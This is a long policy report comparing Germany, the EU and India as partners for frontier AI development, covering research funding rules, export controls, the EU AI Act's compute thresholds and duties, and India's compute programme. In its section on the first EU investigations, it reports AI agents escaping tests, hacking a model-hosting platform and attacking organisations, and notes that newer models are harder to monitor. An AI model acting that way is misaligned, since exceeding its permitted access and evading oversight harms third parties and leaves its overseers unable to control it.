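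Supporters of civil clauses have a historical argument, since German universities served the Nazi war effort, and a practical one, since military work brings secrecy. Secrecy is hard to reconcile with doctoral theses that students must publish and with laboratories full of foreign colleagues. Verfassungsblog's *Bayerns Weg zur Förderung der Bundeswehr* (2025) adds that Bavaria's law undermines the separation of civilian and military life. Opponents say that Russia's war against Ukraine has made that separation hard to justify, and that a method that protects a hospital's computers will also protect an army's. For AI security, the opponents' case seems stronger to me.

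 The same experiment often serves attack and defence, so a rule based on who might use the result can exclude work that protects civilians.

### One grant at two universities

Suppose the Cyberagentur, a federal cybersecurity research agency owned by the interior and defence ministries, offers a professor in Tübingen €2 million to study how attackers steal model weights. The professor can argue that protecting a model from theft is peaceful. But the university signs the contract, so its administration will check the charter first and may ask a committee for advice. Students may protest, as they did when Amazon came to Tübingen's research campus. If the university refused, the professor could sue and would have a good chance of winning, but the money might be gone by then.

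A professor in Munich could accept the same grant without this debate, because Bavarian law bars the university from having a civil clause. A colleague who disliked military funding could still decline to take part.

Both professors would have the same problem if the agency classified the results. A doctoral student could not publish the thesis, foreign members of the group might need clearances they could not get, and an ordinary computer science department has no secure rooms. The work would fit better at the Bundeswehr's own university near Munich or at one of the defence institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, a large applied-research organisation. A foreign partner can therefore avoid most civil clauses by working with these institutions, though it may lose access to the best people in Tübingen.

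### Exports and foreign researchers

German researchers need a licence from the export-control office, BAFA, to send listed technology outside the European Union, even by email or through a shared server. Published results and basic research are exempt. An EU-wide general licence covers most transfers to the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. It does not cover India, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, so projects with those countries would need more paperwork.

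Germany has no general counterpart to the American deemed-export rule. A foreign doctoral student in Munich can usually work with listed technology without a licence, unless the work is connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. This makes hiring easier but complicates projects with American companies. If a US licence excludes some nationalities, the German partner has to keep employees of those nationalities away from the material, but German anti-discrimination law makes it risky to sort employees by origin.

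Germany also has no equivalent of France's restricted laboratories. Security services can check visa applicants from certain countries, but universities otherwise decide whom to admit. In June 2023 the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg stopped accepting researchers whose only funding came from the China Scholarship Council, a state body that expects its scholars to be loyal to the Chinese government. Other universities still accepted them, so a candidate whom Erlangen-Nuremberg refused could apply elsewhere.

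A partner might worry that China could obtain sensitive research through German universities. In April 2024 federal prosecutors had three Germans arrested on suspicion of working for China's Ministry of State Security. The prosecutors alleged that the suspects had used a company in Düsseldorf to arrange a research agreement with a German university, which led to a study of parts for ship engines. They also alleged that the suspects had exported a special laser to China without a licence. The alleged scheme did not involve AI, but a similar contract with a computer science department could be used to obtain AI research.

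### Electricity, data centres and capital

Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told The Decoder that German power generation had fallen to its 1985 level. The fall is due partly to weak demand from industry and partly to the closure of the last nuclear plants in 2023. In 2024 Germany imported at least 25 terawatt-hours more electricity than it exported, while France had a record export surplus of 89 terawatt-hours.

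German wholesale electricity cost about €79 per megawatt-hour in 2024, compared with about €58 in France. At those prices, electricity for a 100-megawatt data centre running all year would cost roughly €18 million more in Germany, before taxes and grid charges. That could decide the choice between two sites, but it is small compared with the cost of the chips. The wait for a grid connection is the bigger obstacle. Around Frankfurt, where most of the large data centres are, a new one may not be connected until the 2030s.

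Germany had about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, but only around half a gigawatt was built for AI. The Schwarz Group is spending €11 billion on a site at Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, which will start with 200 megawatts. If it opens on schedule at the end of 2027, Cohere will be able to run its models in Germany, since Schwarz is also due to provide the merged company's cloud infrastructure.

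A shortage of private capital is a tighter limit. German start-ups in all industries raised roughly €7 billion of venture capital in 2024, while Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round in September 2025. German savers and insurers have plenty of money, but little of it goes into young companies, which helps explain why Aleph Alpha depended on a supermarket group.

### A testing institute still taking shape

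When Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, the German government had no access to it. In June the National Security Council decided to create an AI safety and security institute modelled on the British one. For now it is a virtual body in Berlin that draws on two existing agencies. Its core was reportedly working by early August, and the government formally announced the launch on 31 August, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles attacks and misuse, while the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, handles unintended failures.

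The institute has produced few results so far. In October the government said that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested it, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*. The government also had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Britain's institute, by comparison, has £66 million a year. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and €75 million a year after that in its paper *AI Security Institute* (2026).

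Funding alone would not attract the right people, because a rule against preferential treatment usually stops federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable civil servants. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a state-owned company, like the federal innovation agency SPRIND, whose own law lets it depart from this rule when it has compelling reasons. The institute could then offer an engineer a job without waiting for a ministry to approve the salary.

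The government says the institute will not regulate, but one of the two agencies that make it up, the Federal Network Agency, also helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Developers may also fear that if they showed the agency a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model, it would pass the information to Brussels and ask for action. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, but it would be hard to keep the details from them while they make up the institute.

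In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) raises the opposite concern, that nobody has to act on what the institute finds. A written rule on which findings leave the institute and who receives them would solve both problems. Germany should adopt this rule before a developer sends the institute its first model.

Handling classified material should be easier for Germany than testing models. The BSI approves the equipment that federal agencies use for state secrets, so it has experience with cleared staff and secure systems. A partner could reasonably share threat reports with it now. Britain remains the better choice for testing an unreleased model until the German institute has its own staff and has completed some evaluations.

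### Pax Silica and the call for controls

Germany joined Pax Silica in June 2026. The Emirati newspaper The National listed it as a member on 25 June, when the American order still blocked German users from accessing Fable 5. In September it also signed the call by Norway, Finland and other middle powers for controls on frontier models.

The two commitments differ in tone but are compatible. At the June event Jacob Helberg, the US official responsible for Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Pax Silica deals with the supply of chips, minerals and energy, while the call deals with the dangers of the most capable models, so a government can want both more chips and stricter tests. Norway and Finland, which led the call, also belong to Pax Silica.

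If Washington made chip supplies depend on its partners' opposition to controls, Germany would have to weigh its carmakers' and machine builders' need for American technology against a declaration it cannot enforce, and it would probably soften the declaration. Its record suggests that it is more likely to delay commitments than to reverse them. Olaf Scholz's government backed the idea of national AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Friedrich Merz's government created one over two years later. A partner can expect Germany to keep such a promise across a change of government, but not by a set date.

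## European Union law and frontier AI

The European Union's AI Act covers French and German developers, as well as any American or Chinese developer that offers a model to Europeans. It came into force in August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking it. Although critics say the law drives frontier work out of Europe, it exempts most research and gives European officials rights over frontier models that Britain's testers lack.

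### The 10²⁵ line

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but as a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (weights) on a large dataset takes about that much compute, so the category includes many models besides those at the frontier.

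The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", whose failure or misuse could do harm across the EU. A model belongs to this class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer can work out in advance where a model will fall. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data, the sum is:

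6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 2.4 times the EU threshold but only about a quarter of California's. Trained on the same data, a model would cross the EU threshold at about 83 billion parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Mistral's Large 4, which uses around 50 billion per token, would cross the EU threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

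The threshold was high when lawmakers chose it in 2023, but it no longer is. If each of the 24,000 or so chips in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the machine could complete the run above in about a month. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher one to spare their own companies. The European Commission can change the number without a new law and says it is reviewing it, but the consolidated text on its *Article 51* page still has 10²⁵.

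Raising the threshold to California's 10²⁶ operations would take most European developers out of the strict class but keep the largest American models in it. It would also release some models that are good at hacking despite being trained with less compute. The Commission could still designate those models based on their size, training data and other criteria, but each would require an official decision, whereas the compute rule applies automatically.

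Developers can also contest the presumption. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that they will, and may argue that their model is less capable than its compute suggests. The stricter duties apply while the Commission decides.

### What developers must do

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the official text's duties for providers, meaning those who put a model on the EU market under their own name. Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties if their licence is truly free and the model does not pose systemic risk.

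A provider of a model with systemic risk has four more duties, even if it releases the model under an open licence. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and it must assess and reduce the risks to the EU as a whole. It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the machines that hold it from cyberattack.

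The EU's AI Act requires a developer to guard its model weights, which gives a partner some assurance. But the Act requires only an "adequate" level of protection, so a company could comply and still lose its weights to a determined foreign intelligence service.

Adapting someone else's model rarely makes a company its provider. The Commission sets the threshold at one-third of the original training compute, which for the model above would be 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A ministry that adapts an open-weight model to answer tax questions would use a tiny fraction of that.

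### Where the exclusions end

Article 2 of the AI Act sets out what the Act does not cover. DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act* quotes the three exclusions that matter most for frontier work.

| The Act leaves out | The exclusion ends |
|---|---|
| Models and systems made and used solely for scientific research | When the model gets any other purpose, such as serving customers |
| Research, testing and development before release | At the first release in the EU, paid or free; tests in real-world conditions never qualify |
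| Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | When anyone uses the system for something else, such as policing or aid |

The military exclusion mentions only AI systems, while the two research exclusions also mention models. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to an army and to banks therefore still has a provider's duties for the model, even though the army's own system falls outside the Act. According to an introductory passage of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a military system comes back under the law if someone uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily. Verfassungsblog points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. An intelligence agency that uses an AI tool to look for flaws in a power company's network is probably outside the Act, but the Act would probably apply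 if the company ran the same tool itself.

The AI Act barely applies to the most sensitive work with a foreign partner. French officials could test an American model on the defence ministry's classified supercomputer without involving the AI Office. National secrecy and export laws would govern that project.

The exclusion for work before release is narrower than it looks. In the Commission's interpretation, a developer can put a model on the market without selling it, for example by using it internally for a process essential to a service it sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house stays outside the law. The exclusion covers a laboratory that tries an unreleased model on test problems, but probably not one that uses the same model to run part of its customer service.

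### A university model, from laboratory to release

Suppose a university in Milan trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough compute for the model to count as general-purpose, but well below the systemic-risk threshold. As long as the researchers only study the model, they have no obligations to the AI Office, though they must still comply with data-protection and copyright law.

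The university then publishes the weights on its website. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* defines a provider to include public bodies and those that release models for free, so the university has legal duties. Under a free licence, it needs only a copyright policy and the public summary of its training data. A data-protection officer and a few researchers could prepare both in weeks if the team kept good records. If the university started charging for the model, it would lose the open-source exemption and have to produce the full documentation.

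The university would have much more to do if its next version were the 2.4 × 10²⁵ model calculated above. If it plans to release the model, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the training run will exceed the threshold. It then needs staff who can test whether the model helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital network. It must also report serious incidents after publication, even though it can't see who runs the model or withdraw it. Few universities have such staff. Most would keep the model for research or let a company release it, and either choice would deprive Europe of a public open-weight model near the frontier.

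### The code of practice

In July 2025 independent experts completed a voluntary code of practice that turns the Act's general wording into specific steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Companies that follow the code can use it as evidence that they comply with the Act, while others must convince the Commission that their own methods are good enough.

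*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has the same legal duties as the others. Its refusal mostly means more work for both Meta and regulators, because officials have to assess its methods from scratch.

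### The first investigations

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not penalise violations until 2 August 2026. Since that date, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

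Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The AI Act supports that claim only weakly, since it does not cover testing before release and contains no general right to see an unreleased model. Developers may still offer early access to avoid trouble later.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, probably on the 24th. That date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and his firm represents companies that have to comply. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models how they secure them, monitor their use and let outsiders evaluate them. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies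 that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. This weakens the complaint that Brussels enforces its technology laws only against Americans.

The harder cases concern agents that broke out of tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar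 with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The companies could argue that these were tests and that the Act does not apply to testing before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as the main legal uncertainty. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission would probably answer that the escapes show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act partly supports this answer, because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", and that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

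The Commission's case is strongest if the escaped model was already on sale in Europe and weakest if it had never been released, since the exclusion only covers work before release. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, which could take years. Developers planning risky tests would be wise to assume that the Act applies, because the precautions cost much less than a fine or another break-in.

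### What the omnibus law changed

The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers. Most of these rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028.

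The omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the omnibus also widened the AI Office's enforcement role and made it easier to process personal data to detect bias. The Office now supervises many applications that a company builds on its own model, so OpenAI, for example, deals with one regulator for both ChatGPT and the model behind it.

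Frontier developers got little relief. The training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations stayed, along with the duties to evaluate and secure models, and enforcement began on 2 August as planned. The duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake took effect the same day.

The omnibus counts slightly against the EU on the fifth test, whether a partner keeps its commitments. Companies that had prepared for the high-risk rules learned for certain only days before the deadline that they could wait. But the Commission had published its proposal the previous November, and the change gave companies more time to comply. Anthropic had much less warning when the US government ordered it to cut off its foreign users.

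### Data protection and copyright

When developers complain about "EU regulation", they often mean laws older than the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires a legal ground for using personal data, and web text is full of names, opinions and medical details. European data-protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that a developer's "legitimate interest" can provide this ground, depending on the case. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on its adult users' public posts. Developers can therefore train on personal data, but they must document why they need it and give people a way to object.

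A 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy and analyse by computer any works they can lawfully access, even if the owners object. Companies may do the same unless the owner has reserved the right, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Act requires providers to detect and respect such reservations. The university in Milan could therefore train on material that a company would have to leave out, but it might face a dispute if it later sold the model.

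Courts are still deciding what else the directive permits. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. American law carries risks too. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. The European rules are stricter about consent, but under them a careful developer knows in advance what to look for.

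### Exports and research security

The EU's dual-use regulation governs exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. National authorities issue the licences, so a French company and a German one may get different decisions on sales to the same customer. The regulation's control list covers various advanced chips and chipmaking tools. The November 2025 update of the list did not include model weights, which the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had tried to control.

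European governments can still stop a transfer of unlisted technology by informing the exporter that the technology may serve a military purpose in a country under an arms embargo, or help to make weapons of mass destruction. This power resembles the American "is informed" letter but has much tighter conditions. A European government could not easily use it to cut off Japan or Canada, which should reassure partners that depend on European technology. These conditions also leave Europe with no quick way to keep a dangerous European model from most of the world.

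Research security is mainly a national matter. In May 2024 the member states recommended that universities assess foreign partners for risks such as theft and military misuse. The recommendation is not binding, so France can vet a doctoral student for two months while a German university decides alone whom to admit. The EU has more control over its own research funding and can close sensitive projects in Horizon Europe, its main research programme, to participants from outside the Union. A partner that wants uniform protection across several European laboratories has to write it into the contract, which may also conflict with German civil clauses.

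### The Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which includes measures to support AI research, particularly in cybersecurity, and to expand data-centre capacity in the EU (Solicitors Journal, 2026). It would also steer public bodies, and perhaps some private companies, towards cloud providers based in Europe. The Commission published the proposal days before the Fable 5 shutdown, which gave its supporters a strong example to cite.

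Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so nobody can yet rely on the money or the extra capacity. The preference for European suppliers would make the law awkward for the United States. Among the most important sources of friction in joint AI work, the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* lists rules on where data may be stored and who may control it. For example, if a European hospital could not send patient records to an American cloud, a joint medical project would have to train part of its model in Europe.

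### Does EU law drive frontier work away?

European users have often had to wait for American AI products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, about four months after the United States and Britain. Ireland's data-protection regulator had raised concerns before the EU launch. In 2024 Meta paused plans to train its AI on European users' posts, and it brought its assistant to the EU only in March 2025. Apple held back its AI features in the EU until spring 2025, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

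These delays show that EU law affects when products arrive. But the AI Act did not cause them, since all three happened before its duties for general-purpose models began and involved privacy and competition law. The delays also affected the sale of finished products, so they are weak evidence about where companies train models.

Developers' warnings are hard to interpret, because companies facing a new rule have a reason to exaggerate its burden. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2023 that his company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. Meta went further, and its licence for the Llama 4 models gave companies based in the EU no right to use them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the Act.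 Their request carries more weight than Altman's threat, because European companies cannot leave as easily.

Surveys also suggest that regulation discourages companies from developing AI in the EU, but they do not measure what companies later did. In 2022 the German initiative appliedAI asked 113 European AI start-ups about the draft Act, and 16% said they might stop developing AI or move outside the EU. The respondents were self-selected and disliked the law, and its text was not yet final. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that more than 60% of EU companies saw regulation as an obstacle to investment, but that figure covers every kind of regulation in every industry.

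Europe was already behind when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the Act alone cannot explain the gap. According to Draghi, nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. They left mainly for larger investors and a larger market. Draghi also found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the remaining barriers between EU countries act like a tariff of about 110% on services. A start-up in Lisbon that wants customers in Warsaw, for example, faces different rules on tax, contracts and employment.

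Britain is a useful comparison because it has its own capital and energy problems but no AI Act. It attracted about $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States. By Stanford HAI's count, neither Britain nor Canada produced more notable models than France in 2025. If the Act were the main obstacle, Britain and Canada should have done better. The comparison is imperfect because Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

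The critics' best evidence may be where American companies put their European research laboratories. Several of the most important are in London and Zurich, which are outside the EU. But DeepMind started in London in 2010, when Britain was still a member, and Google had engineers in Zurich years before the EU drafted the Act. Both cities also have outstanding universities nearby. EU law may now give companies a small extra reason to expand there rather than in Paris or Munich.

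A developer also gains little by moving its training runs out of Europe, because the Act applies to any model on the European market, wherever it was trained. OpenAI has the same duties whether it trains a model in Texas or in France, and could avoid them only by giving up some 450 million potential customers. The Act can therefore delay a launch or discourage a small company from building a large model, but it gives a frontier developer almost no reason to choose a data centre in Texas over one in Europe. The stronger reasons are cheap electricity and a quick grid connection.

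The cost of complying with the AI Act falls hardest on the next European challenger. Testing a model for weapons risks costs much the same whether the developer has ten million users or ten thousand, and the European Commission estimated that a training run at the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations costs tens of millions of euros. A company that spends billions on training can easily pay for the additional staff, but paying them could leave a company at the threshold with less money for its next model. This is a good argument for raising the threshold and for publicly funding testers who could help smaller developers.

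### A legal right to information

The Act also gives the EU the power to examine a model without the developer's consent, which no other potential partner in this comparison has. The AI Office can demand the developer's documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model on the European market through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code. A developer that gives misleading answers risks a fine. Britain's AI Security Institute can examine a model only if the developer agrees.

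The duty to report has already given the Commission information. Officials told reporters in late July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their hacking incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The power to fine had not yet taken effect, so goodwill may have played a part. Still, it is much harder for a company to stay silent about bad news when the law requires a report and names the office that receives it.

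The Commission has begun to build the expertise to use these rights. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, it has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and its lead scientific adviser is the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also setting up secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. But the most demanding duties still depend largely on developers' own reports. In an open letter in November, three civil-society groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others asked EU leaders to provide the capacity to check those reports, including claims about computing power and test results. Until the EU has that capacity, Britain will remain better at testing models, although the EU has the stronger legal position.

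The roles of tester and enforcer are hard to combine, because companies are more open with a tester that cannot punish them. Sharing the results with allies is also difficult. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators once the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement, but Britain's testing institute is not a regulator. A partner that wants more than published findings should ask early for an arrangement that covers testing institutes.

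Other countries may benefit from European rules without any agreement. Schwab and colleagues describe two views of whether these rules change models elsewhere. On the first, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just write more documents for Europe. On the second, the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view seems more likely for security and testing, since a company that fixes a dangerous flaw for European customers has little reason to leave it in the model it sells in Japan.

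The EU's rights apply only within its own market, however. The Act cannot force Anthropic to offer Europeans a model that it would rather keep in the United States, or protect Europeans from another American export order. Political pressure could weaken these rights further. When Brussels fined Google €890 million in July under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would give him another grievance. If the Commission dropped the proceedings in exchange for lower tariffs, developers would learn that they could take less care in answering its next request for information.

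## India: skilled people, limited computing power and an independent foreign policy

India can offer a frontier developer a huge supply of software engineers and more than 100 million users of ChatGPT alone. It offers much less in research or models. Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 included none from India. The government is also struggling to find users for the chips it subsidises. In November 2026 India signed a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, but it still buys weapons and oil from Russia, and analysts disagree about how closely it will align with Washington.

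### Engineers, researchers and languages

Foreign companies run more than 1,700 offices in India, known as global capability centres, which employ about 1.9 million people. Most write software or handle finance and support for the parent company, but a few centres do serious research. Microsoft has had a research laboratory in Bengaluru since 2005, and Google opened an AI laboratory there in 2019. An American developer can hire in India this way without waiting for an agreement between governments, and can apply its own security rules in its offices there. But an order like the one in June would bar those employees from accessing the company's models.

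India's engineers are much stronger in software than in frontier research. A company can find five hundred people in Bengaluru to build products around a model much more easily than ten who have run a very large training job. India is the second-largest contributor to AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). But Indian institutions produced only about 1.4% of the papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2023, compared with about 30% for the United States and 23% for China. Many of the best Indian researchers work abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that India had concentrated on getting hardware and building Indian-language models while neglecting data, talent and research.

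India's languages are a more unusual contribution. The constitution lists 22, and hundreds more are in daily use. Models, and often their safeguards, work less well in languages with little training data, so a tester who speaks Marathi or Assamese may find failures that an English-speaking team would miss. By July 2026 the government's repository, AIKosh, held more than 14,000 datasets and 331 models.

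Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the state should spend more of its money on this kind of data, because chips get cheaper every year without Indian help. Future price falls do not help a start-up that needs to train a model now, but the argument has become stronger as more of the subsidised chips sit idle.

### How the IndiaAI Mission works

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of Rs 10,372 crore, or about $1.1 billion (a crore is ten million). About 44% of the budget goes to computing, and about 19% each to foundation models and start-up financing, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026).

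Actual spending has been far lower. The Mission spent Rs 19 crore in the year to March 2025. The government budgeted Rs 2,000 crore for the following year, cut that to Rs 800 crore, and set aside Rs 1,000 crore for the year to March 2027. Even if the Mission spends all of this, it will have used less than a fifth of its five-year budget after three years.

Private companies such as Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta, rather than the state, buy and install most of the chips. They bid to rent them out, and the government pays part of the user's bill. The average lowest bid in the first three rounds was about Rs 115 per chip per hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). After the subsidy, users pay about Rs 65, or roughly 70 US cents.

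Of the 190 projects the Mission had approved by March 2026, government bodies ran 78, start-ups and small companies ran 76, and academics and students ran 36, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). So the scheme mainly helps people who apply AI rather than study it.

### Forty-five thousand chips in many places

The Mission had more than 45,000 chips on offer by June 2026. In the first round, companies promised 18,693 chips, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s, the standard training chip of 2023, and 1,480 newer H200s. The Mission's head, Abhishek Singh, said in The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026) that the total should reach roughly 100,000 by the end of the year. The round under way in October would add only 10,000, so the total will probably fall far short of that target.

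A single American cluster, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips by March 2025. India's entire programme has less than a quarter as many, split among more than a dozen companies at separate sites.

The separation of the 45,000 chips matters more than their number. If they were all H100s in one building, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, they could reach California's frontier threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. But some are much weaker, such as Intel's Gaudi 2, and chips in different cities cannot exchange data fast enough for an ordinary training run of that size. Yotta's plan for more than 20,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips, described in ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA*, could do more for Indian model-building than another round of small purchases if enough of the chips are in one place.

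India currently has more AI chips than it uses. A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and Financial Express cites an estimate that nearly 80% of the Mission's chips sit unused. By August the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, which 45,000 chips could supply in less than nine days. That total evidently excludes some companies building models, since the government had promised one of them, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours. Even with Sarvam's share added, the 45,000 chips could supply the total in less than a month.

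Demand is weak partly because India's large IT companies prefer global cloud services, which meet legal requirements in many countries at once. Few Indian start-ups train models. They raised $1.3 billion last year, a tenth of what Anthropic raised in one round in September 2025.

The government now plans to let the chip owners sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world so that they stay profitable. This could create a security problem. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* predicts that Chinese developers, who are short of chips, will be keen to rent India's spare ones as long as American export controls don't fully cover remote use. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an H100 could then train on one in Mumbai. India could prevent this by requiring chip owners to check who their customers are and what they are training, but the owners would lose business they badly want.

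### Sarvam, BharatGen and the other models

The Mission has selected twenty model proposals, and the developers keep the intellectual property. The best-known results are the 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models from Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up. BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, has produced a 17-billion-parameter model for Indian languages. Other developers have made models for speech and video.

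Sarvam's larger model has about a tenth as many parameters as Mistral's Large 4. EKA-1, which the Bengaluru company Socket AI launched in November, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. By the calculation used earlier for European models, its training took at most about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over 1% of California's threshold.

Independent test results for Indian models are scarce, so buyers depend largely on developers' own comparisons, using tests the developers chose. Rajagopalan, in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*, calls the country's models promising but narrow. Narrowness matters little in a model meant to answer farmers' questions in Telugu. EKA-1 can also run on machines with no internet connection, which suits a ministry or a bank. But none of these models could replace Claude or GPT for difficult programming or for finding flaws in a network.

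India's AI projects also depend on foreign technology. ZenteiQ trained the two small Dhīr models, announced alongside EKA-1, on chips in Google's cloud. India is building its own chip factories, but the largest, Tata's plant in Gujarat, will use processes several generations too old for AI processors.

### Data centres and the power to run them

India had nearly 1.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in operation by mid-2026, almost five times its 2020 level, according to Mint's *The great compute buildout*. Only part of this capacity serves AI. The promised investment is much larger, as the table shows.

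| Project | Stage |
|---|---|
| Microsoft in Hyderabad | Opened in August 2026 |
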